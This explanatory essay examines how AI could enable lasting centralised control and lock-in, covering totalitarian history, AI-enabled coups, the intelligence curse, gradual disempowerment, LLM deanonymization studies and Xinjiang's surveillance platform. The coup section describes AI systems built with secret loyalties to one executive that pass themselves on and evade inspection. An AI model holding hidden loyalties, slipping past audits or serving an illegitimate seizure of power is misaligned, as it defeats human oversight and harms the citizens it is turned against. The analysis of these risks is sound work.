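# AI-enabled central control, the pressure on individuals to conform, and the risk of lock-in

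## What lock-in is and why oppressive regimes have ended

AI-enabled central control occurs when a government, a company or a small group uses artificial intelligence to decide what other people may do, and no other body can overrule the decision. People who study it worry about how harsh such control might be, and even more about how long it might last. The most oppressive governments of the twentieth century mostly fell or softened within a lifetime. If AI made it easy to find objectors and risky to object, a society could have too few people left to correct its mistakes, and a bad order could then persist for a very long time, an outcome usually called lock-in.

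### An officer with bad news

In the spring of 1941, Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade the Soviet Union. In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan blames this partly on the concentration of power, which let one man's quirks decide the fate of millions, and partly on fear. Under such a government, pointing out a looming disaster comes close to dissent, and dissent comes close to disloyalty. An intelligence officer who has good evidence of an invasion, but whose leader doesn't believe it is coming, may therefore soften the report or withhold it.

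Dissent means openly expressing or acting on disagreement with those in power or with a prevailing norm. Sending the honest report is dissent, even if the officer is a loyal communist who only wants to win the war. Softening it is conformity, which means bringing one's speech or conduct into line with what others expect, whether or not one agrees. Stalin has centralised control, since he decides what others may do and no other body can overrule him. The officer has no independent newspaper to take the evidence to and no rival party that would gain by raising it. Pluralism is the coexistence of different values, ways of life and independent centres of power. Under pluralism, such a newspaper or party would probably exist, and one officer's silence would matter less because somebody else could raise the alarm at lower risk.

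Softening the report doesn't change the officer's own opinion, but totalitarian rulers wanted to change what people believed. Caplan says they aimed to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. He thinks this ambition explains most of the brutality, since holding on to power required only a small fraction of it. Over 100 million civilians died, and the rulers still mostly failed to win people's minds. Many people joined the party for the economic benefits, and the rulers' methods alienated much of the population. Timur Kuran, another economist, calls it preference falsification when social or political pressure leads people to publicly express views they don't hold. People who merely comply may act quite differently once the danger passes, because they have hidden objections that converts lack.

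### Who does the enforcing

Unlike the officer, who fears the secret police, many people who keep an objection to themselves are thinking about their colleagues, customers or neighbours. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill asked what power society may legitimately exercise over the individual, and observed that society can carry out its own mandates without officials. When it does so wrongly, or in matters where it should not interfere, Mill called the result "social tyranny". Its penalties are usually lighter than the state's, but he thought it more formidable than many kinds of political oppression because it leaves fewer means of escape and reaches much further into the details of life.

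Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America* (1835), had already made a similar complaint about the United States. An American author could write as he pleased within the barriers that the majority had raised, but would regret stepping outside them. Tocqueville thought this was because America had a single authority with nothing beyond it, so a dissenter had nowhere to find shelter. Under an absolute government, he wrote, the people may take the dissenter's side. In a free country with a monarch, the dissenter may find cover behind the throne, and elsewhere the aristocracy or the democrats may support him.

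Tocqueville claimed that freedom of mind was more at risk in the United States than it had been in Europe under the Inquisition. The teaching notes in EDSITEment's *Tocqueville* (2018), from the US National Endowment for the Humanities, warn that students may find such statements very extreme, and this one is hard to defend as a comparison of suffering. It is easier to defend the point that a dissenter needs a second power for protection, and that a united majority can remove that protection about as thoroughly as a king can.

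State and social enforcement also overlap. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual survey of the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, finds that media self-censorship is growing in 39 countries. Editors there drop stories to avoid censorship or persecution. The threat comes from the state, but the state need not act on it each time, and readers see no sign that a story was dropped.

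### Two definitions of lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, define the term by way of uncertainty. An important feature of humanity's long-term future becomes locked in at a particular time if two conditions hold:

1. Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
2. After that time, the uncertainty is much smaller, and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability.

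Finnveden and his co-authors define this uncertainty by what an imaginary forecaster would believe after watching millions of civilisations like this one. The forecaster still treats some things as chance, such as the weather or the DNA of people not yet born. Lock-in has happened if the forecaster would once have called the future of some important feature open, but would now call that feature very likely to persist for a very long time. People's own sense of certainty is not a reliable test, because a frightened population may be quite sure that nothing will ever change and be wrong.

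Finnveden and colleagues worry most about lock-in where every powerful actor holds values from the same narrow set, and they have in mind a duration of at least millions of years. Writers on totalitarianism use a shorter timescale. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses the term "stable totalitarianism" for a regime of complete, enforced subservience that lasts for centuries or millennia.

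Lock-in can be good or bad under this definition. Human extinction counts, and so would an irreversible guarantee of basic human rights, which Finnveden and colleagues think might be worth having. They acknowledge as a weakness that the definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from the settled view of a society that has reflected at length and remains open to new arguments.

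In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord instead defines lock-in as happening when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". This is closer to ordinary speech, but it leaves unclear who would be making the change. Finnveden and colleagues raise the case of entities created with a preference against certain changes. Suppose a machine of this sort runs a country and is able to change the constitution but never will. It is hard to say whether change is "almost impossible" here. The imaginary forecaster can predict that the constitution will stay without settling that question.

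### North Korea is durable but not locked in

North Korea is a real example of the same problem. The Kim family has ruled it since 1948, a span of 78 years and two handovers from father to son. A farmer there has practically no way of changing the political system, but Kim Jong Un could change a good deal of it tomorrow. On Ord's wording, whether the system is almost impossible or fairly easy to change depends on which of them one has in mind.

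Finnveden and colleagues allow for something to be stable against some threats and not others, which fits North Korea better. The regime looks very stable against anything its farmers might do, but much less so against its ruler's decisions, his death, or a war. A well-informed observer might give good odds that it will survive another five years, but would be foolish to give the same odds for five hundred. The regime is therefore durable, but its long-run future is still open.

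Caplan offers a reason to expect that a "hermit kingdom" that cuts off contact with freer countries will not last indefinitely. Isolation can probably add a few generations to its life, because its future leaders grow up less exposed to foreign ideas. But it also stops borrowing useful ideas, so it progresses very slowly. Eventually its neighbours may be so far ahead that they can remove the government at little risk. North Korea's nuclear weapons weaken that last step, since they keep the risk to an attacker high however poor the country becomes, so the Kims may stay in power longer than Caplan's argument would suggest.

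### What brought such regimes down

The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years. Soviet communist rule lasted 74 years, from 1917 to 1991 (80,000 Hours gives 79, which does not fit the dates). The Kim family has ruled North Korea for longer than either. 80,000 Hours attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes to some combination of outside competition, internal resistance and failed succession.

Nazi Germany is the clearest case of a regime ended by outside competition. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and Caplan sees every reason to think that he would have ruled for life with the less aggressive foreign policy his own generals favoured. Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia also fell to foreign armies. Other countries can also weaken a regime without invading. Soviet citizens, and senior officials above all, could see that people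 in freer countries were richer and happier. Caplan thinks this comparison is probably the main reason new leaders so often moderated the system they had inherited.

That makes outside competition hard to separate from succession. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their regimes changed afterwards. Nikita Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. His colleagues removed him and stopped public talk of the party's "mistakes", but they did not bring back mass murder. By 1985 reliable veterans of the Stalin years were hard to find, and the Soviet leadership went to the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms led to much larger changes. The Eastern European satellites collapsed in 1989 and the Soviet Union itself in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping won power soon after Mao's death in 1976 and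 moved the country towards markets and a more ordinary dictatorship.

Finnveden and colleagues report an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. This is weak evidence against Caplan's view, because the average dictator is unlike Stalin. Caplan points out elsewhere that almost all dictators in history have had to share influence with other people and have risked a coup if they ignored them. Such a ruler may well lose office long before old age becomes a problem. Stalin's Soviet Union, the last years of Hitler's Germany and the Kims' North Korea come much closer to rule by one person, and in such regimes the leader's death can be the first real chance for change in decades.

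Internal resistance is the most disputed of the three. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises held that dictators must follow public opinion or face overthrow. Caplan (2007) replies in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* that Mises seriously overestimated how much the threat of revolution disciplines dictators. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid.

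This is strong evidence that misery alone doesn't bring down a government, but weaker evidence that resistance is useless. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish revolts that succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside from revolts that succeed even though the regime's supporters fight them throughout. A crowd with no chance against a loyal army may have a good chance against a wavering one. On that reading, popular resistance matters mostly when leaders, soldiers or police have already begun to doubt the regime.

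All of this rests on very few cases. Caplan treats the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one data point because the events were so closely connected. He argues that totalitarian rulers faced a dilemma, because contact with freer countries corrupted their successors and isolation left their countries behind. His account still implies, worryingly, that a totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, since there would be no other countries to envy or fall behind.

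### Autocracy today, and where AI comes in

No such government is in sight, but autocracy is common. Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Some countries are close to the dividing line, so the number of autocracies could be from 84 to 105. About 6 billion people, 74% of the world's population, live in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. That share can jump when one large country crosses the line, and India, Indonesia and Pakistan all now count as autocracies.

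Most of these 92 governments differ greatly from Stalin's. Fifty-seven are electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections that fall short of free and fair, and the other 35, including China and North Korea, are closed autocracies. Autocracies that begin to democratise succeed about 70% of the time, but only 18 countries are currently democratising, while 44 are becoming more autocratic.

AI might weaken all three forces that ended earlier regimes. 80,000 Hours argues that a state with much better AI than its rivals could dominate them, that surveillance could expose resistance before it became a threat, and that an AI system could go on pursuing a dictator's goals after his death. Caplan is sceptical about the surveillance argument. He grants that Orwell's telescreens would catch more dissenters, but argues that totalitarian governments were already stable as long as their leaders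 stayed committed, and that the real danger to them came from closet sceptics inside the party. If he is right, surveillance would do little to prolong a regime unless it also covered the elite.

The argument for taking the risk of lock-in seriously has several steps, and it could fail at any of them. AI takes over work that soldiers, police and officials do now, so rulers need the cooperation of fewer people. It also makes objectors easier to find, so rulers can penalize many more people, and for much smaller offences. People who expect a penalty keep quiet, and their silence leads others to think nobody objects. Rulers then stop hearing about their mistakes and feel no pressure to fix them. If this lasts until the rulers have also dealt with foreign rivals and their own succession, there may be nobody left who is both willing and able to change course.

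## How AI reduces rulers' need for other people's cooperation

Suppose a president wants to cancel an election he expects to lose. He needs officials to draft the order, soldiers or police to clear the streets, workers to keep the trains and power stations running during protests, and taxpayers to fund all of this. If enough of these people refuse, the election goes ahead. AI could weaken this check, because a machine that can do the work of a soldier or an official can replace one who refuses.

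### Why rulers have needed so many people

People influence governments and economies explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people also have implicit influence, because states and companies can't run without human work. This dependence may matter more than voting, but it is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a state run without human work.

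Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive largely because they relied on their citizens. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Even tax collection depends mostly on people paying without being forced to. Autocrats face some of the same pressure. In South Korea and Taiwan, investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy two generations later.

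Technology has previously changed how much rulers depend on other people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could fight with it, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron then let rulers arm a large part of the population. As mass infantry replaced the charioteers, power spread out and economic inequality fell. AI could have the opposite effect if a few people control the machines that fight and work.

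Rulers' dependence on their people has never guaranteed decent treatment, however. Stalin needed peasants to grow grain, and he still starved millions of them. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can refuse together and the ruler would suffer from the refusal before they did.

### A coup with fewer accomplices

A coup doesn't require the support of the whole army. *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours profile by Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, mentions cases where a few battalions took power by persuading other forces not to step in. Yet coups almost never happen in mature democracies. One likely reason is that plotters would have to approach many officers and officials, any of whom could refuse or report the plan.

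In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power without other people's cooperation. The simplest way is for a head of state to insist on military and government AI systems that obey him personally. A president who wanted to cancel an election could then order machines to clear the streets instead of asking a colonel to do it. The machines would refuse only if someone had trained them to reject illegitimate orders.

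Secret loyalties are harder to stop than open ones, which a parliament or a court might notice and object to early on. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines the head of an AI company telling its systems to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, which then passes it on to the one after. The company sells its products to the government and the army, where they work normally until he decides to use them. Inspectors might miss the loyalty even with plenty of time. If the company is far ahead of its rivals, only its own systems may be capable of checking its products, and those systems would be loyal to him too.

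A small group could also gain an advantage by keeping the best AI to itself. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models without releasing them. With a large enough lead, such a group might have the equivalent of millions of skilled planners and programmers, while everyone who might stop it would have much weaker tools. The group might break into many military systems at once and switch them off.

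Hadshar worries that armies are usually slow to adopt new technology, because an army that has bought little AI has had little practice in checking it, and a crisis could then push it to buy a lot at once. The Manhattan Project took only four or five years when the United States thought it was racing Germany to the atomic bomb. She adds that plotters would not need to automate the whole army, since a small automated force might be enough if everyone else believed it had already won.

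That last point also weakens the argument, because if a few battalions have sometimes been enough, a shortage of willing soldiers isn't what prevents most coups. The bigger problem in a mature democracy may be that judges, civil servants and engineers would ignore the plotters' orders afterwards. Robot soldiers could occupy a ministry or a power station but not run it, so the plotters would also need AI that could do the work of the people inside, which is a much more demanding requirement.

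### When strikes and taxes lose their force

Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. If AI does nearly all the work, most people will no longer bring in much money, so governments and companies will have little financial reason to educate, pay or support them. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse.

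The term "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that lives off oil has to pay for wells, trucks and ports, but gains little revenue from better schools. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil states have some reason to develop other industries because their oil will run out, and they need at least a few people to extract it. AI doesn't run out in this way, and it could eventually do the work of soldiers and officials as well.

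Oil states differ widely in how well they provide for their people, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource incomes of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose research Drago and Laine cite, argue that the rulers of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies built generous welfare states to keep people quiet because they faced credible threats of revolt.

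A ruler may look after people he doesn't need if he is afraid of them. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect anyone for long. A ruler can go back to repression once the threat has passed, and AI could help him spot a revolt early and defeat it with cheap drones. Their reply is plausible, but it means that in an autocracy the intelligence curse depends on AI making revolt hopeless, as well as on economics.

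Norway is a more hopeful case. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and is still rich and democratic. The usual explanation is that it had a stable democracy and an honest bureaucracy before it found oil. Hadshar takes this seriously, but suggests that Norway may have stayed rich and democratic because it depends less on oil than the Gulf states, where she puts the share at around 70%, or Equatorial Guinea, where she puts it at 90%. Which explanation is right matters because she expects nearly all state revenue to come from AI eventually. Today's established democracies have a fair chance if good institutions protected Norway, but their constitutions may not help them much if its lower dependence on oil did.

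Comparing the Democratic Republic of the Congo with Norway gives some evidence that institutions matter. According to Drago and Laine, the Congolese government gets about a third of its revenue from mining, which is close to Norway's share from oil. Yet the World Bank estimates that almost three in four Congolese lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, so the share of revenue from resources can't fully explain how well a country's people live. But Norway has never depended almost entirely on oil, so its success doesn't tell us whether a strong democracy could survive on AI revenue alone.

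Strikes would lose force for a similar reason. Most workers can withhold something that their employer or government needs. When dockworkers walk out today, ships wait and shops run short. If machines unload the ships, the former dockworkers can still protest, but the goods keep moving. Hadshar describes labour as something valuable that nobody can seize from a person, which is slightly too strong, since Stalin's labour camps forced people to work.

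She expects governments to share some of the wealth, so mass poverty isn't her central prediction for rich countries. A person living on state payments may even be better off than a worker is today, but he has no work to withhold if the government cuts the payments or cancels an election.

One objection is that democracies give votes and benefits to pensioners and unemployed people, who don't produce much either. Hadshar agrees that people value political equality for its own sake, but doesn't want to rely on this alone, since most of the world doesn't live in a democracy and beliefs could change quickly. Pensioners are also a weak test of how a democracy would treat its citizens if it needed almost none of them to work, a situation no democracy has faced yet. Democracies with pensioners still need millions of workers, most of whom have parents and expect to retire themselves.

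### When no one seizes power

The intelligence curse is still about powerful people neglecting everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if nobody tried to take it. A company that keeps humans in charge of every decision may lose business to a rival that hands decisions to faster AI. Governments may likewise fear falling behind other countries. Managers and officials who hand decisions to AI do better than those who resist, and after enough such small decisions, their institutions hardly need people.

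Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up around 70%, so people shape the economy both by working and by buying things. If their share of income falls towards zero, companies will have less reason to make what people want. As AI companies grow richer, they can also spend more on influencing laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. People might remain wealthy but have little say over where the economy is going. In a worse outcome, AI systems could outbid them for land and energy until many can't afford basic goods.

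This does not necessarily lead to centralised control, because there may be no state, company or small group in charge. But it would make such control easier to establish later, because few people would be able to stop anyone who tried. Hadshar distinguishes between humans and AI systems ending up in power mostly for ease of analysis, and expects the two outcomes to share many causes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This seems to be a real weakness, because for much of the process the people losing their jobs could still vote and strike, and they would have good reason to slow it down. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the pressures reinforce each other, so a government trying to protect jobs would face lobbying from ever richer companies and competition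 from other states. These are reasons to expect resistance to be difficult, but they don't show that it would fail.

A coup, the intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment would look quite different to someone living through them.

| Route | Who acts | Speed | What people would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup | A head of state, a company executive or another small group | Perhaps years of preparation, then a sudden seizure | Little beforehand if the loyalties are secret |
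| Intelligence curse | Governments and companies that follow their financial interests | Probably years or decades | Lower wages, weaker public services and more state revenue from AI companies |
| Gradual disempowerment | Many organisations, with no common plan | Probably years or decades | Perhaps very little, since growth and elections could continue |

They could also happen together. Hadshar describes a future United States that still holds elections. Parties use AI to help choose their candidates, and the large technology companies that build this AI bias it towards candidates who approve of the companies. The candidates compete to offer jobless voters the most generous payments, while a few very rich people decide foreign policy and investment. Voters might see no reason to protest, because they would be getting richer and could still vote.

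### What one person's refusal achieves

Suppose the president asks a civil servant to sign the order cancelling the election. Today, if she refuses, he has to find somebody else, who may also refuse or may call a journalist. If AI can do her job, he can bypass her immediately, and he may not ask her at all. Hadshar worries that automation could remove the officials who would have opposed a power grab, and that the systems replacing them may have no good way to report wrongdoing.

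Her refusal would therefore achieve less even if the punishment stayed the same. She may well be willing to lose her job if she thinks refusing has a one in five chance of stopping the order, but she probably won't be if she thinks the chance is one in five hundred. Some people would refuse on principle whatever the odds, but there may not be enough of them to stop a determined president.

AI could also weaken strikes. A nurse or train driver who joins a general strike today adds a little to the pressure on the government. If AI can run the hospitals and trains without them, they take the same risk but add almost no pressure. They can still march, write and vote, but the government loses less by ignoring them.

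Some insiders could become more important for a while. A president with an automated army still depends on the engineers who train and repair it, and a few dozen of them refusing to work might do more damage than a thousand soldiers refusing to fight. The engineers are only a limited check on the president, because a few dozen people are easier to watch, bribe or replace than an army, and 80,000 Hours expects that AI companies may automate many of their own employees' jobs too.

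### Why power may stay distributed

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours also gives reasons why this may not happen. AI may be less powerful than many people expect. In particular, using AI to build better AI may speed up progress only slightly, in which case no developer could get far ahead and stay there. Strong commercial competition could also give ordinary customers access to very capable models.

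The evidence up to October 2026 gives this argument some support. AI companies use their own systems in research, so the feedback is no longer hypothetical, but several developers in the United States and China are still competing in advanced AI. This counts against the idea that the first company to use AI in its research would immediately leave the others behind. It is weaker evidence about what will happen once AI can do that research with hardly any human help. The gap between companies' unreleased models may also be larger than the gap between their public products.

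Competition is better protection against a company than against a government. Hadshar points out that a head of state could buy personally loyal systems from several competing suppliers, unless the suppliers agreed to refuse. Competition may even speed up the slower routes, because companies that fear their rivals have more reason to replace workers quickly. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, assumes that power remains spread among many governments and companies. He still finds it plausible, though he doesn't claim it is likely, that unemployment, surveillance and disinformation could together lead to catastrophe. His scenario illustrates how many governments and companies can hold power while the people under them have very little.

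Regulation could also help prevent power from becoming extremely concentrated. Voters, journalists and many rich and powerful people would lose out from this, and 80,000 Hours expects them to fight hard to stop it if they can tell what is happening. But a power grab may look like ordinary lobbying until quite late. Hadshar also thinks that AI could make owners of capital so rich that many would accept losing their influence. A law that lets officials closely supervise AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power, but may make it easier for the officials to do so.

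People may also hold back from using AI to seize power because they don't trust it to do what they tell it. A president would hesitate to replace his guards with machines that might turn on him. This distrust could prevent some coups, but the protection weakens as AI becomes more reliable. Research that makes AI follow instructions faithfully is valuable, but it may also remove one of a would-be dictator's main worries.

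Evidence on the automation of work is more reassuring for now. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of average revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. As of 2026, rich democracies still rely mainly on taxing people's earnings and spending, so a general strike would hurt them badly.

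How long rulers will still need other people's cooperation is very uncertain. In one survey that 80,000 Hours cites, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that all human occupations would be automated only by 2116. The 69-year gap suggests that neither date deserves much weight.

Wages may also be a poor warning sign. Manual work looks harder to automate than office work, so builders and electricians could gain bargaining power before they lose it. Hadshar hopes that people would use this time to strengthen their institutions. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If something like this is right, workers could be earning more than ever shortly before their strikes stop having any effect.

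## How AI makes it cheap to find dissenters

A ruler who could manage without most people's labour would still want to know who might organise against him. Finding out used to take many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time employees and about 180,000 informers in a country of 16 million, or roughly one person in 60. Much of their work was listening, reading and writing reports, and AI can now do a lot of that.

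*Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025, Associated Press) describes the Yangs, a farming family in eastern China who want to complain to Beijing that local officials are seizing their one and a half acres. They have tried to go there 20 times in the past few years, but masked men grab them, often before they leave. Their train tickets, hotel bookings, purchases, messages and calls go to the government, and more than a dozen cameras surround their house.

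To stop the Yangs in time, the police have to collect records, link them to the family, work out what it intends, rank it above thousands of other families and alert somebody nearby. AI helps much more with some of these steps than with others.

### Collecting and linking records

Police can use many records without AI. For example, a railway that sells tickets against identity numbers can pass those numbers to the police. AI matters more where a person used to have to look or listen. Analysts whom Kang cites estimate that China has one camera for every two people, and no police force could watch that much footage. Software that recognises faces and number plates turns the footage into a list of who was where, which an officer can search. Speech recognition makes calls searchable in much the same way.

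Governments then have to connect the records. In 2009, deadly riots broke out in Xinjiang, the far western region where most Uyghurs live. Three engineers who then worked for the regional government told the Associated Press that officials met afterward and concluded that the police had missed the warning signs because they couldn't identify the people they considered dangerous. The police had many databases, but they weren't connected. The regional government set out to combine data from banks, railways and phone companies, and officials demanded information on suspects' relatives going back three generations.

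Identity numbers make most of this linking possible without AI. But they don't reveal who wrote an anonymous post, which until recently might have taken a skilled investigator hours to work out. Older automatic methods could identify people from tables of birth dates or film ratings, but not from ordinary prose.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could deanonymize online accounts. To have known answers to check against, they either removed the identifying details from accounts whose owners had publicly linked them to their real names, or split one person's posts into two profiles. The system could decline to guess. Recall is the share of people it correctly identified, and precision is the share of its guesses that were right.

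| Task | People to identify | Candidates | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the owner of an account on Hacker News, a technology forum | 338 | Anyone on the open web | 67% | 90% |
| Find a person's Hacker News account from their LinkedIn profile | 987 | About 89,000 accounts | 45% | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user's earlier and later comments | 5,000 | 10,000 profiles | About a third | 99% |
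| Match users across Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 profiles | 2.8% | 99% |

An older statistical method found only 0.1% of the people in the LinkedIn task. The film result is low mainly because most users gave the model very little information, and nearly half had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, Lermen and colleagues found 3% of users with one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more. People who post a lot are therefore much easier to find.

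People who link an account to their CV aren't trying very hard to hide, so the system would probably identify a smaller share of careful dissidents. The most realistic test used interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published in partly redacted form. The system proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists, and Lermen and colleagues judged nine of them correct, though they couldn't fully verify the matches.

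A government may not need such methods for websites in its own country, because it can order the company running the site to hand over account details. These methods are more useful against people who post on foreign sites. They also give companies and private groups an ability that once belonged mostly to the police.

### Inferring opinions and associations

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether nine language models could infer eight personal attributes, including age, location, occupation and income, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4, the most accurate, got 85.5% right on its first guess. In one example, a commuter complained about waiting to make a "hook turn" at a nasty junction, and GPT-4 inferred that the writer was from Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. When software removed every place name it could detect, GPT-4 still got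 the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

The researchers had labelled the profiles by hand, counting only attributes they were fairly sure about. The 85.5% therefore measures agreement with a careful human reader about people who had revealed something about themselves. The models cost about a hundredth as much as the human labellers and took far less time.

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) extracted an average of 86 attributes per person from Reddit accounts. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that even simple classifiers could often guess traits such as gender and country of origin better than chance, although the results varied considerably between communities.

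Political opinion was not one of Staab and colleagues' eight attributes, so their result doesn't measure how well a model can spot an objector. Spotting one is probably easy when people say what they think, because a model can read a complaint about the mayor as well as a clerk can. It is much harder when people keep quiet. An official who sounds loyal but has private doubts leaves little for a model to read, and Caplan thinks this kind of person most endangers a totalitarian regime.

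People's associations are easier to monitor because phone records and shared journeys reveal them even if nobody says anything political. The police may still notice a cautious person because a cousin was careless.

### Ranking people and alerting officials

Too many people complain for the authorities to visit them all at once, so they have to choose whom to visit first. According to Kang, administrators in Xinjiang sorted people into high, medium and low risk, often with scores out of 100. They took points off for growing a beard, being aged 15 to 55, or being Uyghur. A clerk could calculate these scores by hand. AI can weigh far more information and update the scores whenever something changes, but foolish criteria will still produce bad scores.

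AI probably makes more difference to alerts, because it can recognise a wanted person while officers still have time to act. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems, including Sfera, which Moscow's metro introduced so that passengers could pay with their faces. By 2022, police had detained 141 Muscovites for taking part in protests after Sfera identified them, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled against Russia over the arrest of one metro protester, Nikolay Glukhin. Some past protesters said police arrested them ahead of big public holidays, before they had done anything new.

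### What it would cost to read everything

Imagine a country the size of East Germany, with 16 million people, and assume that the state can capture 10,000 spoken and written words from each of them every day. Language models read text in small chunks called tokens, and suppliers charge by the token. English takes roughly 1.3 tokens per word. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the sum is:

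- 16 million people × 10,000 words × 1.3 tokens = 208 billion tokens a day
- 208 billion tokens × $1 per million = $208,000 a day, or about $76 million a year

That is less than $5 per person per year. At $40,000 each, a round figure for a modern salary, the Stasi's 90,000 employees would cost $3.6 billion a year, not counting payments to informers. Prices differ widely between models, but the reading would cost less than the staff at any price below about $47 per million tokens. The Stasi also never came close to reading or hearing everything that everyone said.

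Lermen and colleagues give a measured price from 2026 for a related task. Their system cost $1 to $4 for each account it tried to identify by searching the web. Running 16 million such searches would cost $16 million to $64 million, and the state wouldn't have to repeat them every day.

These sums leave out much of what the state must do. It must obtain people's words, which may mean installing microphones, forcing phone companies to cooperate or breaking encryption. It must also transcribe and store them. Most importantly, officials must follow up on the people the system flags. If it flags one person in a thousand each day, they have 16,000 people to visit daily, an unknown number of them flagged by mistake.

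### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

The police in Xinjiang have built a system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, that covers every stage from collecting data to issuing alerts. Human Rights Watch (2018) found police procurement notices, dating from August 2016 onwards, which confirm that they set up the platform. The most detailed account is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), which is based on a copy of the phone app officers use to send information to the platform and receive tasks. A German security company reverse-engineered a version of the app from November 2017. Human Rights Watch never logged in or saw the central system, so much more is known about what officers had to do than about how the platform chose its targets.

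The platform takes in data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones, as well as records of electricity, petrol and parcels. Officials add what they learn on home visits, including a person's blood type, exact height and car colour. The platform files all of this under the person's identity number. Some checkpoints also collect the identifying codes of people's phones without telling the owners.

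The system then looks for anything unusual. It may flag people who drive a car registered to someone else, leave their home area without permission or stay abroad "too long". The app treats 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Officers can also report people who don't socialise with their neighbours or often avoid using the front door. Some people come under investigation only because a relative has a new phone number.

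If a household uses an unusual amount of electricity, an officer receives the dates and meter readings and goes to find out why. He picks a reason from a menu, such as new appliances, building work or farming, and can ask the police to investigate further if there is no good explanation. When a checkpoint recognises someone on a list, officers can receive instructions through the app to collect more information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

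A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim went wherever he liked for a week after his release from detention. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and officers took him to a police station. They told him the list changed every day and that he should avoid public places.

Little of this requires advanced AI. Software recognises faces and number plates, but much of the platform seems to run on simple rules, such as investigating when the driver isn't the car's registered owner. CETC, the state-owned military contractor behind the platform, had announced a programme that would predict terrorism from people's everyday behaviour. Human Rights Watch concluded that the platform may be less sophisticated than officials advertised, though the central system could contain methods that the app doesn't reveal.

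The platform also needs a lot of labour. Since 2014, Xinjiang has sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor residents, or about one for every 65 Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. That is close to the Stasi's ratio if its informers are counted, although the Xinjiang officials had other duties too. One of them complained that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red. Automatic flags in Xinjiang seem to have created more work for officials than they saved.

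The app also monitors the officials. It records their location when they submit a report and scores them on how well they complete their tasks. An officer who chooses to leave a family alone takes a risk, especially since the same campaign detains officials suspected of disloyalty. Such a system can make it harder for a ruler's helpers to quietly refuse orders, even where the ruler still needs many of them.

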